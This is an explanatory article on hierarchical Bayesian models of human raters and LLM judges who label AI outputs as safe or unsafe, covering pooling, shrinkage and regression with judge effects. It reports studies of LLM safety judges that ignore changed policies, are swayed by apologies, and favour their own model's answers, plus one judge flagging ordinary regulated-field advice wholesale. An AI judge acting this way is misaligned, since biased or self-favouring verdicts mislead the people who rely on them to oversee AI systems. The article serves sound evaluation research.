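# Hierarchical Bayesian models of raters and judges in safety classification

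## Why a safety label depends on who gives it

A safety label is a verdict, safe or unsafe, on a conversation or a single output of an AI system. Developers use these labels to train filters and to measure how often a system does harm. The labels come from human raters or from LLM judges, which are language models instructed to do the same job. Here, "judge" means either one. Judges disagree, and a hierarchical Bayesian model is a statistical method for describing how. It gives each judge its own tendencies and error rates, assumes that the judges come from a wider population, and estimates the judges and the population together, so data about one judge inform the estimates for others.

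In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and 8 were unsure. The ratings differed by race, with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters calling the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters.

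The conversation is one of 350 that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues released in *DICES Dataset* (2023). Every rater labelled all 350, so raters did not differ because some had harder conversations to judge. The team dropped 19 of the original 123 raters for poor work, such as racing through the task or giving every conversation the same label. Some noise surely remains, as Aroyo and colleagues admit, but carelessness does not easily explain a split of 61 to 35. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict unsafe. Two raters could therefore give the same verdict for quite different reasons.

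Most labelling tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If three of these 104 raters were chosen at random, a majority would call the conversation unsafe about 63 percent of the time. In the other 37 percent of draws, the same conversation would enter the dataset without an unsafe majority.

### LLM judges and their built-in standards

A language model used in place of the 104 people gives one answer quickly, but that answer also reflects a standard acquired in training. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly such standards hold in 13 judge models, ten general-purpose and three built for safety work.

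The first experiment tested whether a judge uses new information in its prompt. Annotators wrote 194 requests around slang and events from after July 2025, later than most of the models' training data, so that nobody could tell safe from unsafe without an explanation. Supplying the explanation raised the judges' average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed unsafe items and false alarms) by 0.06. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations did not consistently improve scores, probably because most of the judges had already learned the regional terms in training. Verdicts also changed more often on requests with rare words. New context seems to help mainly when a judge's training covered little of the subject.

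The researchers then changed the definition of safety. One variant declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe; another declared any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even neutral information. On the multilingual requests, more than 15 percent of verdicts should have changed, but about 5 percent did. The judges were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. When the prompt kept the same rules but asked the judges to sort requests into "A" and "B", with no mention of safety, they changed more than twice as many verdicts. They could evidently apply much of the new rule, so misunderstanding it probably doesn't explain why they changed so few verdicts when the prompt mentioned safety.

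Other evidence suggests that LLM judges adhere more closely to the policy they are given. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four judges records of AI agents at work and swapped a strict policy for a lenient one that covered the same risks. Between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Their sample deliberately included many borderline cases, which may account for part of the difference from the 5 percent that Alloula and colleagues found. But rewordings that three annotators had certified as equivalent also changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, beyond the changes that occur when the same judge gets an identical prompt again. An LLM judge's standard can thus depend on the policy's wording as well as its content.

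Surface features of an answer can also change a judge's safety label. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) took answers to safety-related prompts, made a copy of each with an apology in front, and asked 11 judges which version was safer. The correct response is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points (wins minus losses), Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was close to neutral at −2. When the answers came from two different models, a more realistic comparison, the effect shrank to between −8 and +15 points. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes may not carry over to current ones. The direction of the effect is more useful to know than its size, because an apology pushed some judges toward the apologetic copy and one judge away from it, so no single correction would fit them all. A three-member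 panel that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose partly for its opposing biases was more robust than the typical single judge, though apologies and the order of the answers still swayed it.

### Three questions about one table of verdicts

Verdicts can be arranged in a table with a row for each item (the conversation or output being judged) and a column for each judge. A reader can ask how often a judge flags items as unsafe, how often a judge is right, or whether a given item is unsafe. People easily confuse these questions, but the table alone is enough to answer only the first.

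The flag rate is the share of items that a judge calls unsafe. Calculating it only takes counting, but a fair comparison requires that the judges saw the same or similar items. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians approved 52 and 70 percent of the same 50 answers from a medical AI. We can tell that one clinician was stricter than the other without deciding which was right.

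Measuring how often a judge is right requires a reference label, which the analyst treats as correct, and the choice of reference can reverse the finding. Aroyo and colleagues also had safety experts label the 350 conversations, and the expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34 percent of them. Thirty percent of the conversations were unsafe only according to the expert, and 4 percent only according to the crowd. The crowd therefore misses many unsafe conversations if the expert label is the reference, whereas the expert raises many false alarms if the crowd's label is.

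Deciding whether an item is unsafe also requires a reference label or an assumption in its place. An analyst might define "unsafe" as "most people in some population would object" and estimate the answer from a sample of raters. Or the analyst might assume that each item has a hidden true status and that judges' errors are independent given that status. Repeated verdicts can then partly substitute for a reference label. *Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) states that medical tests with unknown error rates and no gold standard require at least two results per individual, and that those results must be independent.

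### The probability terms in small numbers

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are unsafe, a prevalence of 10 percent. A judge flags 80 of the 100 unsafe items, so its sensitivity, the probability that it flags an unsafe item, is 80 percent. It passes 810 of the 900 safe items, so its specificity, the probability that it passes a safe item, is 90 percent. It flags the other 90 safe items, which brings the total to 80 + 90 = 170 flagged items, a flag rate of 17 percent.

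Now take a much worse judge, with a sensitivity of 35 percent and a specificity of 85 percent. It flags 35 + 135 items, which is also 170. The general relation, which *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) uses for medical tests, is:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Anyone who knows both error rates can run it backwards:

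prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the better judge this gives 0.07 / 0.70, or 10 percent, which is the correct rate. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the raw rate from an imperfect LLM judge is generally biased. The paper estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set that both humans and the LLM judge have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with intervals, since a poor judge makes the corrected estimate unstable. This happens because the formula's divisor approaches zero as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1.

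Real judges differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. These counts depend on how common violations are as well as on each judge's error rates. In the example above, a judge that errs on 10 percent of both unsafe and safe items would make 10 misses and 90 false alarms, so it would seem too quick to flag even though its two error rates are equal.

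In the same example, the probability that an item is unsafe before any verdict, called the prior, is 10 percent. The likelihood is the probability of the observed verdict under each possibility. For a flag from the better judge, it is 80 percent if the item is unsafe and 10 percent if it is safe. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, the probability that the item is unsafe given the verdict. The better judge flags 170 items, of which 80 are unsafe, so the posterior is 47 percent and a flagged item is still slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe.

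On the logit scale, this calculation becomes addition. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is 0 at 50 percent, −2.20 at 10 percent and +2.20 at 90 percent. A flag from this judge is eight times as probable for an unsafe item as for a safe one, and the logarithm of 8 is 2.08. Adding 2.08 to −2.20, the logit of 10 percent, gives −0.12, which is 47 percent again. A flag from a second judge of the same quality, with independent errors, adds another 2.08 and raises the posterior to 88 percent. The scale also suits models of strictness, because strictness can rise without limit while the flag rate stays below 100 percent. One extra unit of strictness raises a flag rate of 10 percent to 23 percent, and a flag rate of 50 percent to 73 percent.

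A judge's flag rate can also have a prior and a posterior, each spread over all values from 0 to 1. If a judge flags 3 of 10 items, the likelihood of that result is 27 percent for a long-run flag rate of 30 percent, and 4 percent for a rate of 60 percent. With a flat prior, which treats all flag rates as equally likely, the posterior has a mean of 33 percent. Its 95 percent credible interval, the range that holds 95 percent of the posterior probability and leaves 2.5 percent on each side, runs from 11 to 61 percent. With 30 flags in 100 items, the interval narrows to between 22 and 40 percent.

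Some uncertainty remains however many items a judge labels. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) examines a Covid-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, where the measured prevalence was 1.5 percent and the test's false positive rate in calibration was 0.5 percent. The posterior for the true prevalence had a second peak at zero, which widened the credible interval. The same problem arises when a judge flags 2 percent of a chatbot's outputs and its specificity might be as low as 98 percent, because every flag could then be a false alarm.

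### What a majority vote and an agreement score discard

A majority vote gives the lynching-tree conversation the same label as one that all 104 raters rate unsafe. It also counts every judge equally, even when some are more accurate than others. For example, suppose three judges make independent errors, and an item is as likely to be safe as unsafe before they judge it. Two of them, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 60 percent, flag the item. The third, at 95 percent on both measures, passes it. The majority label is unsafe, but by Bayes' rule the probability that the item is unsafe is 11 percent.

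Agreement scores summarize the table further, which loses more detail. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six LLM judges' assessments of the same chatbot responses. On English requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, the judges' safety verdicts matched 74 percent of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Readers can't tell from either figure that one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the responses unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all.

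Agreement scores can hide how consistent individual judges are. Suppose, as an extreme case, that five judges pass every item and a sixth flags every item. Pairs of judges then agree 67 percent of the time and alpha is −0.2, which is worse than chance. Yet each judge is perfectly consistent, and their six flag rates are enough to reconstruct every label.

High agreement can mislead as well, because judges may share an error. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four LLM judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, and when they disagreed with the human labels, they were mostly too lenient. GPT-5.5, for example, was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. The comparison is exploratory and covers only 50 items, but a panel that shares a bias like this can agree closely and still be too lenient. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*,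 argue that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality set of labels. They propose a probabilistic model of the annotators instead, which attaches a degree of certainty to each label.

Any such model needs an assumption about how much the evidence about one judge should affect the estimate for another. Complete pooling gives all judges a single flag rate, which would blend Haiku's strictness with the leniency of the other five LLM judges. No pooling estimates each judge only from that judge's own verdicts, so a rater with 10 labels gets an interval as wide as the one above, even if many colleagues have labelled thousands of items. Partial pooling estimates each judge from both that judge's verdicts and a population of judges, which the model estimates at the same time. The shrinkage formula determines how far each estimate moves toward the population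 mean.

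## How partial pooling estimates each judge's flag rate

A hierarchical model of flag rates needs two counts from each judge: the number of items the judge labelled, n, and the number the judge flagged, y. The lowest level of the model connects these counts to the judge's long-run flag rate, θ (theta). The count y follows a binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ:

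y ~ Binomial(n, θ)

This model treats a judge's verdicts as independent given θ. It also has no term for the items, so it assumes that all judges label comparable items.

The next level describes the population that the judges come from. A Beta distribution is convenient here because it covers exactly the range from 0 to 1:

θ ~ Beta(a, b)

The beta distribution of flag rates across judges has mean m = a / (a + b). In a case study for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, Carpenter uses kappa for the sum a + b. The variance is m(1 − m) / (kappa + 1), so for a given mean, a larger kappa means that the judges' flag rates cluster more closely around it.

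Nobody knows a and b in advance, so the model estimates them from the whole panel's verdicts. For any candidate pair, the probability of one judge's count, averaged over all the flag rates that judge might have, is

P(y) = C(n, y) × B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b)

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y items out of n, and B is a standard function called the beta function. Multiplying these probabilities across the panel gives the likelihood of the candidate pair. Every judge's count therefore affects a and b, and through them the estimate for every other judge.

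Once a and b have values, Bayes' rule gives the posterior for a single judge. The population density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), and the likelihood of the judge's count is proportional to θ^y × (1 − θ)^(n−y). Multiplying them adds the exponents, which produces another Beta distribution, Beta(a + y, b + n − y). Its mean is

estimate = (a + y) / (kappa + n) = w × (y / n) + (1 − w) × m, where w = n / (n + kappa)

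The estimate is a weighted average of the judge's own rate and the population mean. The population counts for as much as kappa extra items, of which the judge flagged a. (Carpenter puts the figure at kappa − 2 items, which is correct for the peak of the posterior but not for its mean.)

### Three judges who each flag half of what they see

Take a large panel whose estimated population is Beta(8, 32). The mean is 0.20, the standard deviation is about 0.06, and the population has the weight of 40 items. Three of the judges each flag half of what they see, but they have labelled 10, 100 and 1,000 items:

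- 5 flags in 10 items: (8 + 5) / (40 + 10) = 0.26
- 50 flags in 100 items: (8 + 50) / (40 + 100) = 0.41
- 500 flags in 1,000 items: (8 + 500) / (40 + 1,000) = 0.49

No pooling would give all three judges an estimate of 0.50. Complete pooling would give them the panel's overall rate, about 0.20 if the three supply only a small share of the verdicts. Neither method suits all three judges. A judge with a true rate of 0.20 has about a 3 percent chance of flagging at least 5 of 10 items, so about three in a panel of a hundred such judges would look this strict by luck. Luck can't plausibly explain 500 flags in 1,000 items, so partial pooling keeps that judge's estimate close to 0.50.

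Shrinkage can also change the order of the judges. A fourth judge who flags 30 of 100 items has a raw rate of 0.30, below the 0.50 of the judge with 10 items. After shrinkage, the fourth judge's estimate is 0.27 and the other's is 0.26. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, found a larger reversal when they estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate, 29 percent above expectation, also had the least precise measurement. Shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5 percent above expectation and moved it from first place to twelfth.

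*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends hierarchical models for AI evaluations partly because samples can be small. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, and a test may yield fewer than 20 data points. The paper pools across benchmarks rather than judges, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark affects the estimate for another. Using data from other benchmarks makes an estimate more stable, but this helps only if those benchmarks are informative about the one being estimated.

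### The normal version and the role of tau

Many models replace the Beta population with a normal distribution on the logit scale. Let x be the logit of a judge's observed flag rate and s² its sampling variance, and let the judges' true logits have mean μ (mu) and standard deviation tau. The weights are now precisions, meaning one divided by the variance:

estimate = (x / s² + μ / tau²) / (1 / s² + 1 / tau²)

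On the logit scale, an observed rate p has a sampling variance of roughly 1 / (n × p × (1 − p)). The judge who flagged 50 of 100 items has a logit of 0 and a variance of 0.04, so the precision is 25. A tau of 0.4 gives about the same spread as Beta(8, 32) and has a precision of 6.25. If μ is −1.39, the logit of 0.20, the precision-weighted average is (25 × 0 + 6.25 × −1.39) / 31.25 = −0.28. This corresponds to a flag rate of 0.43, close to the 0.41 from the Beta version.

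Changing tau while keeping everything else the same moves the estimates all the way from complete pooling to no pooling:

| Between-judge standard deviation (tau) | 5 flags in 10 | 50 flags in 100 | 500 flags in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Infinite (no pooling) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

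As tau approaches zero, the population's precision grows without limit and outweighs any amount of data from one judge. That precision approaches zero as tau becomes very large, leaving each estimate to depend only on the judge's own rate. The formula fails for a judge who flags nothing, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. Carpenter's second hierarchical model avoids this by modeling the counts as binomial and using the normal distribution only for the population.

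Gelman and Hill, in *Multilevel linear models*, apply the normal version to 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses across 85 Minnesota counties. They estimate a standard deviation of 0.76 within counties and 0.33 between them, so the population of counties carries about as much information about a county as five measurements from it. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest raw average but only two measurements, so its own data get about 27 percent of the weight in its estimate. Complete pooling would have hidden the differences between counties that the study was meant to find. Gelman and Hill see no reason, other than convenience, to fix tau at zero or infinity when they can estimate it from the data.

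### How the data inform tau

Observed flag rates vary partly because judges differ and partly because each judge labels a limited number of items. We can calculate the variation from the second source and subtract it from the total.

Suppose every judge labels 100 items and the average flag rate is 0.20. If all the judges had the same true rate, chance alone would give their observed rates a variance of 0.20 × 0.80 / 100 = 0.0016, a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Now suppose the observed rates have a variance of 0.0055, a standard deviation of 7.4 points. The excess, 0.0039, is an estimate of the true variance between judges. Its square root, about 6 points, is an estimate of tau on the scale of flag rates rather than logits.

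With the same numbers, rearranging the Beta variance formula gives a kappa of 0.16 / 0.0039 − 1 = 40, so the estimated population for this panel would be Beta(8, 32). The model weights a judge's own rate by the share of the observed variance that is true variance between judges. For a judge with 100 items, that share is 100 / 140, or 71 percent.

Sometimes the observed rates vary less than chance would predict. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance then gives a negative estimate, so tau is usually set to zero, which produces complete pooling. With only a few judges, the observed variance is erratic, so the prior on tau can strongly affect the estimates.

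### What exchangeability assumes

The judges' flag rates are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution stays the same under every reordering of the judges:

p(θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_J) = p(θ_π(1), θ_π(2), …, θ_π(J)) for every permutation π of the J judges

According to *Hierarchical Model*, a hierarchical model assumes exchangeability and the chosen shapes of the distributions, though people usually write it as independent draws from a population. Exchangeability means that shuffling the judges' names would not change what an analyst expects before seeing any verdicts.

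Judges can be exchangeable even if their flag rates differ widely, nobody picked them at random from a real pool, and they received different numbers of items. Their rates also need not be independent. If nine judges each flag about 20 percent of items, an analyst should expect the tenth to flag about 20 percent too, and partial pooling relies on this dependence.

The Beta model assumes somewhat more than exchangeability. If an analyst knows that a panel has three strict judges and three lenient ones, but not which are which, the six rates are exchangeable because the judges' names carry no information. The rates are not independent draws from one population, though, because identifying the three strict judges would prove that the other three are lenient. For an infinite supply of exchangeable judges, De Finetti's theorem guarantees that the rates behave like independent draws from some unknown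 population. The theorem does not specify that population's shape, so the Beta form is a further assumption.

Knowledge about particular judges breaks exchangeability. If one LLM judge used a stricter policy than the rest, the analyst would expect it to flag more items, even without having seen any verdicts. The model should include that difference, for example by giving each policy its own mean. The number of items a judge rated can also be informative about its flag rate. Gelman and Hill noticed that counties with more radon measurements tended to have less radon. Similarly, raters who label fewer items could have higher flag rates if those who find the material upsetting both flag more of it and quit sooner.

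### Why shrinkage lowers total squared error

An unpooled flag rate is correct on average but noisy. Shrinkage reduces the noise at the cost of a bias toward the population mean. If an estimate puts weight w on the judge's own rate, its expected squared error, averaged over the population of judges, is

w² × sampling variance + (1 − w)² × true variance between judges

For judges from the Beta(8, 32) population who label 10 items each, the square root of this error is 12.5 percentage points with no pooling, 6.2 with complete pooling and 5.6 with partial pooling. With 100 items each, the figures are 4.0, 6.2 and 3.3. With 1,000 items each, partial pooling barely improves on no pooling, and both come to about 1.2 points.

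That calculation assumes a population, but Charles Stein found in the 1950s that shrinkage can help without one. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, describes the result for three or more means estimated from independent, normally distributed measurements with the same known variance. Some shrinkage estimators then have a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true means are.

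James and Stein published a simple rule of this kind in 1961. It takes k measurements, each with a noise variance of 1, and any guess g. It moves each measurement toward g by the fraction (k − 2) / S of its distance, where S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and g. If every true mean equals g, the expected total squared error is 2 instead of k. If g is a bad guess, S is large and the measurements hardly move, so the guess does little harm. Efron and Morris used the average of the measurements as g, which changes k − 2 to k − 3 and requires at least four measurements.

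Stigler (1990) explains the result with a graph of true values against observed ones. Noise spreads out the observed values, so the best-fitting line for predicting truth from observation has a slope below 1. Taking each measurement at face value means using a slope of 1. Shrinkage estimates the better slope from the data by subtracting noise variance from observed variance, as in the calculation of tau. The graph also helps explain the minimum of three. A line through the origin can fit one point exactly, and a line with a free intercept can fit two, which leaves no misfit to exploit.

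Efron and Morris tested the method on baseball. They used the batting averages (the share of attempts that produce a hit) of 18 players after 45 attempts each in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. After rescaling the averages to a noise variance of about 1, they estimated that each one should move 79 percent of the way to the group mean. This adjustment reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and made the prediction more accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

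Complete pooling, which treats all 18 players as equally good, would have achieved most of that improvement. Its total error, calculated from the published averages, is about 5.7 on the same scale, only slightly worse than that of partial pooling. With a panel of judges who differ widely, partial pooling would have a larger advantage over complete pooling and a smaller one over no pooling.

Stein's guarantee covers total error, so shrinkage can still make an individual estimate worse. Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because he was an unusually good hitter, started the season at .400. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to .290, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season. His record in earlier years was the kind of knowledge that breaks exchangeability. Limiting how far any estimate may move from its own data would have put him at .351, though stricter limits give up some of the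 overall gain.

The theorem also doesn't specify which quantities to pool. Vassend and colleagues discuss adding the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. The expected total error still falls. But an observed 40 percent of foreign cars shrinks toward 27 percent, and if the analyst records the same data as 60 percent domestic cars, that figure also shrinks toward roughly 27 percent. The two estimates contradict each other because they add up to less than 100 percent. A Beta model of flag rates avoids this problem as long as the analyst codes every judge the same way. If the analyst uses pass rates for all judges instead, the population mean becomes 0.80 and the judge with 10 items gets an estimate of 0.74, which is equivalent to a flag rate of 0.26.

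Stein's result requires equal sampling variances, which judges who have labelled 10, 100 and 1,000 items don't have. Stigler notes that unequal variances raise serious mathematical difficulties, which statisticians have overcome only for specially weighted measures of error. The case for shrinking these judges' estimated flag rates therefore depends mainly on the population model being roughly right.

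### Empirical Bayes and full Bayes

Efron and Morris estimated the amount of shrinkage from their data and then treated the estimate as certain. This method, called empirical Bayes, plugs the best-fitting values of the population parameters into the formula for each judge and ignores the chance that those values are wrong. The three-judge example uses the same method with its Beta(8, 32) population.

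Full Bayes gives the population parameters priors of their own and averages over everything that remains plausible:

estimate = average of (kappa × m + y) / (kappa + n) over the posterior for m and kappa

Carpenter fitted this model to the same 18 players. The posterior for the population mean was narrow, but the 80 percent interval for kappa ran from about 25 to 211. With kappa at 25, a player's own 45 attempts get 64 percent of the weight, and Clemente's estimate would be about .35. With kappa at 211, they get 18 percent, and his estimate would be about .29. Full Bayes averages over the whole posterior for kappa, which gives him an estimate of .32.

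Stan does the averaging by simulation. It generates thousands of plausible combinations of population parameters and individual rates, and each player's estimate is the mean of that player's simulated rates. This can go wrong when the between-player standard deviation may be near zero, because the individual rates must then be very close together and the sampler's steps are too large for such a narrow region. Carpenter's first run of the logit version produced 87 warnings of this kind. After he rewrote each player's logit as μ + tau × z, where z follows a standard normal distribution, and made the steps smaller, the effective number of independent draws for tau rose from 236 to 3,634.

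Modelling choices still affect the estimates under full Bayes. Clemente's estimate fell from .32 to .29 when the model used a normal population on the logit scale and a different prior for its spread. The 80 percent interval for tau ran from 0.03 to 0.32, so Carpenter considered the data consistent with complete pooling.

With several hundred raters, empirical Bayes and full Bayes usually give nearly the same estimates, because the posterior for the population parameters is narrow. With five LLM judges, they can differ sharply. Empirical Bayes might estimate tau as exactly zero and give all five judges the same flag rate, whereas full Bayes would also give weight to larger values of tau and leave some difference between the judges. Full Bayes also generally gives wider intervals for each judge, because they include the uncertainty about the population parameters.

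## Regression models with judge effects and item effects

A judge's flag count is hard to interpret if some judges received worse items than others. A developer might send its most alarming conversations to its most experienced raters, who would then have high flag rates even if they were lenient. A regression model deals with this by predicting each verdict from both the judge and the item. For judge j and item i:

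logit P(flag) = μ + a_j + b_i, with a_j ~ Normal(0, tau²) and b_i ~ Normal(0, omega²)

The intercept μ is the log-odds of a flag when an average judge rates an average item. The judge effect a_j measures the judge's strictness, and the item effect b_i measures the item's tendency to be flagged. The model estimates the spread of the judge effects, tau, and of the item effects, omega, so it partially pools both sets of effects. Estimates for judges and items with few labels shrink toward the average judge and the average item, respectively.

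Suppose μ is −2, so an average judge flags an average item 12 percent of the time. A strict judge has an effect of +0.7 and a lenient one −0.7. On an average item, they flag with probabilities of 21 and 6 percent. On a more troubling item with an effect of +2, the probabilities are 67 and 33 percent. The judges are 1.4 logits apart in both cases, but the gap in flag rates is much wider on the second item. (A high b_i means only that judges tend to flag the item. If they share a blind spot, a harmful item can have a low one.)

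The intercept μ, converted to a probability, is the chance that an average judge flags an average item, which is easy to mistake for the panel's flag rate. If that chance is 12 percent, tau is 0.5 and omega is 2, the average flag rate over all judges and items is about 23 percent. The rate is higher because items well above the average add more to it than items equally far below subtract, since a probability of 12 percent can fall by at most 12 points. To report a flag rate, an analyst should therefore average the predicted probabilities instead of converting μ.

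Judge effects can be large in practice. In *GIM* (2026), five LLM judges scored the same responses to 820 prompts. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient and Claude 4.5 Haiku the strictest. They were 1.10 logits apart, enough to move a probability from 50 to 75 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was stricter than average, so an analyst could not have predicted its strictness from the earlier Gemini model.

*GIM* estimates the five effects as fixed constants that sum to zero, not as draws from a population distribution. *CyclicJudge* (2026) also treats each judge's offset as a constant. This is reasonable if the analyst cares only about those judges and has plenty of data on each. In *GIM*, each judge supplied roughly 40,000 scores, so partial pooling would hardly change the estimates. A population distribution is more useful when some raters have labelled few items, or when the analyst wants to predict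 how a new judge will behave.

### Why crossed verdicts are not independent

Data are crossed when several judges label the same items. Verdicts that share a judge or an item are more alike than verdicts picked at random. If an analyst treats all the verdicts as independent, the overall flag rate will seem more certain than it is.

With J judges who each label the same I items, the sampling variance of the overall flag rate is approximately

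judge variance / J + item variance / I + remaining variance / (J × I)

At a flag rate of 20 percent, a single verdict has a variance of 0.16. In a hypothetical case, differences between judges account for 0.0036 of this (a standard deviation of 6 percentage points), differences between items for 0.06, and everything else for the remaining 0.0964. If ten judges each label the same 50 items, treating the 500 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, while accounting for judge and item effects gives 4.2. With 100 judges, the first figure falls to 0.6 but the second only to 3.5, because there are still only 50 items.

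If two judges label the same 50 items, the item effects cancel when we subtract one judge's flag rate from the other's. The standard error of the difference is then 6.2 points, compared with 7.9 if each judge had a separate set of items. Ignoring the crossed structure understates the uncertainty in the overall flag rate and overstates it in the difference between two judges.

Repeated runs of the same LLM judge create a similar problem. Luettgau and colleagues ran AI agents about ten times on each of 165 tasks and found that an agent usually either passed or failed every attempt at a given task. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. A statistical model that let the success probability vary more flexibly across tasks predicted their data better than an ordinary binomial model. Similarly, when an LLM judge gives the same verdict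 on an item ten times, the last nine verdicts add little information to the first.

Batching items can also make ratings dependent. According to *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), when an LLM judge rates several items in one prompt, its rating of the fifth item may depend on its rating of the fourth. The paper's model includes terms for the preceding rating and the start of a batch, and an intercept for each batch. Shuffling the items prevents any one item from always having the best position, but it doesn't make ratings within a batch independent.

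### Ordered scores and cutpoints

Many judges give scores instead of flags, perhaps from 0 for harmless to 10 for extremely dangerous. A linear regression would treat the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. An ordered-logistic model drops that assumption. It places each item on a continuous latent scale and estimates the cutpoints that divide the scale into scores:

logit P(score ≤ k) = c_k − φ

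Here φ (phi) is the sum of the intercept, the judge effect and any other effects, and c_k is the cutpoint just above score k. A higher φ makes high scores more likely. With only two possible scores there is one cutpoint, and the model reduces to logistic regression.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses this model to assess LLM judges. In its example, a fictional researcher, Florence, grades answers to open-ended questions and wants to know whether an LLM judge can replace her. All the data are simulated, so the paper demonstrates a method but provides no evidence about how real LLM judges behave.

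In one of its examples, the cutpoints on either side of a score of 5 are −0.20 and 1.29. An answer with φ = 0 then has a 33 percent chance of scoring 5 and a 22 percent chance of scoring 6 or more. If a stricter judge lowers φ by 1, the chance of 6 or more falls to 9 percent. The gap between neighbouring cutpoints ranges from 0.62 to 1.82, so one extra point means quite different things in different parts of the scale. (The paper describes scores from 1 to 10, but its ten cutpoints imply eleven scores, and the accompanying software example uses 0 to 10.)

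All the judges in *Skewed Score* share one set of cutpoints, so the model can represent a judge who is stricter or more lenient than another, but not one who avoids extreme scores and rates almost everything between 4 and 7. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each version of a judge's prompt, such as the original or a paraphrase, its own cutpoints. This more flexible model has many more parameters, so partial pooling would be especially useful for a rater with only a few dozen scores.

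### Detecting self-preference

An LLM judge may favour its own outputs. Raw scores can't establish this, because those outputs may simply be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that when a strong model rates its own answers above a weak model's, quality and bias can both widen the gap.

A regression can separate a judge's preference for its own model from real differences in quality by including a term for each combination of judge and author. Suppose human raters place LLM A's answers 0.5 above LLM B's on the latent scale. A judge built on LLM A places them 1.1 above, and a judge built on LLM B places them 0.1 above. Compared with the humans, the first judge favours its own model by 0.6, and the second favours its own by 0.4. Without the human ratings, we would know only that the judges differ by 1.0, and either judge's bias could account for all of it.

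Dubois and colleagues simulate this case with one human and two LLM judges. The model has an intercept and effects for judges and authors, plus a separate term for each of the six combinations. These ten free parameters describe only six averages, so the priors partly determine the size of any single term. The data do determine the difference of differences used in the example above, so an analyst should report that instead. Dubois and colleagues are cautious about their result. The credible intervals partly overlap, and adding the combination terms improves prediction only slightly. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score Analysis*, a guide to the software, describes the preference as significant.

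Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, apply a similar idea to real judges. Nine language models answered 596 prompts and then scored one another's answers, and three trained human raters scored every answer too. The regression predicts a judge's score from

- the average human score, with a separate slope for each judge
- the judge's general leniency
- whether the judge wrote the answer
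- whether another model from the judge's family wrote it
- the quality being scored, such as helpfulness or completeness

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings would predict, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower ones. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. The self-preference was about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1. The positive effects for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained when ordered-logistic models replaced the linear regression.

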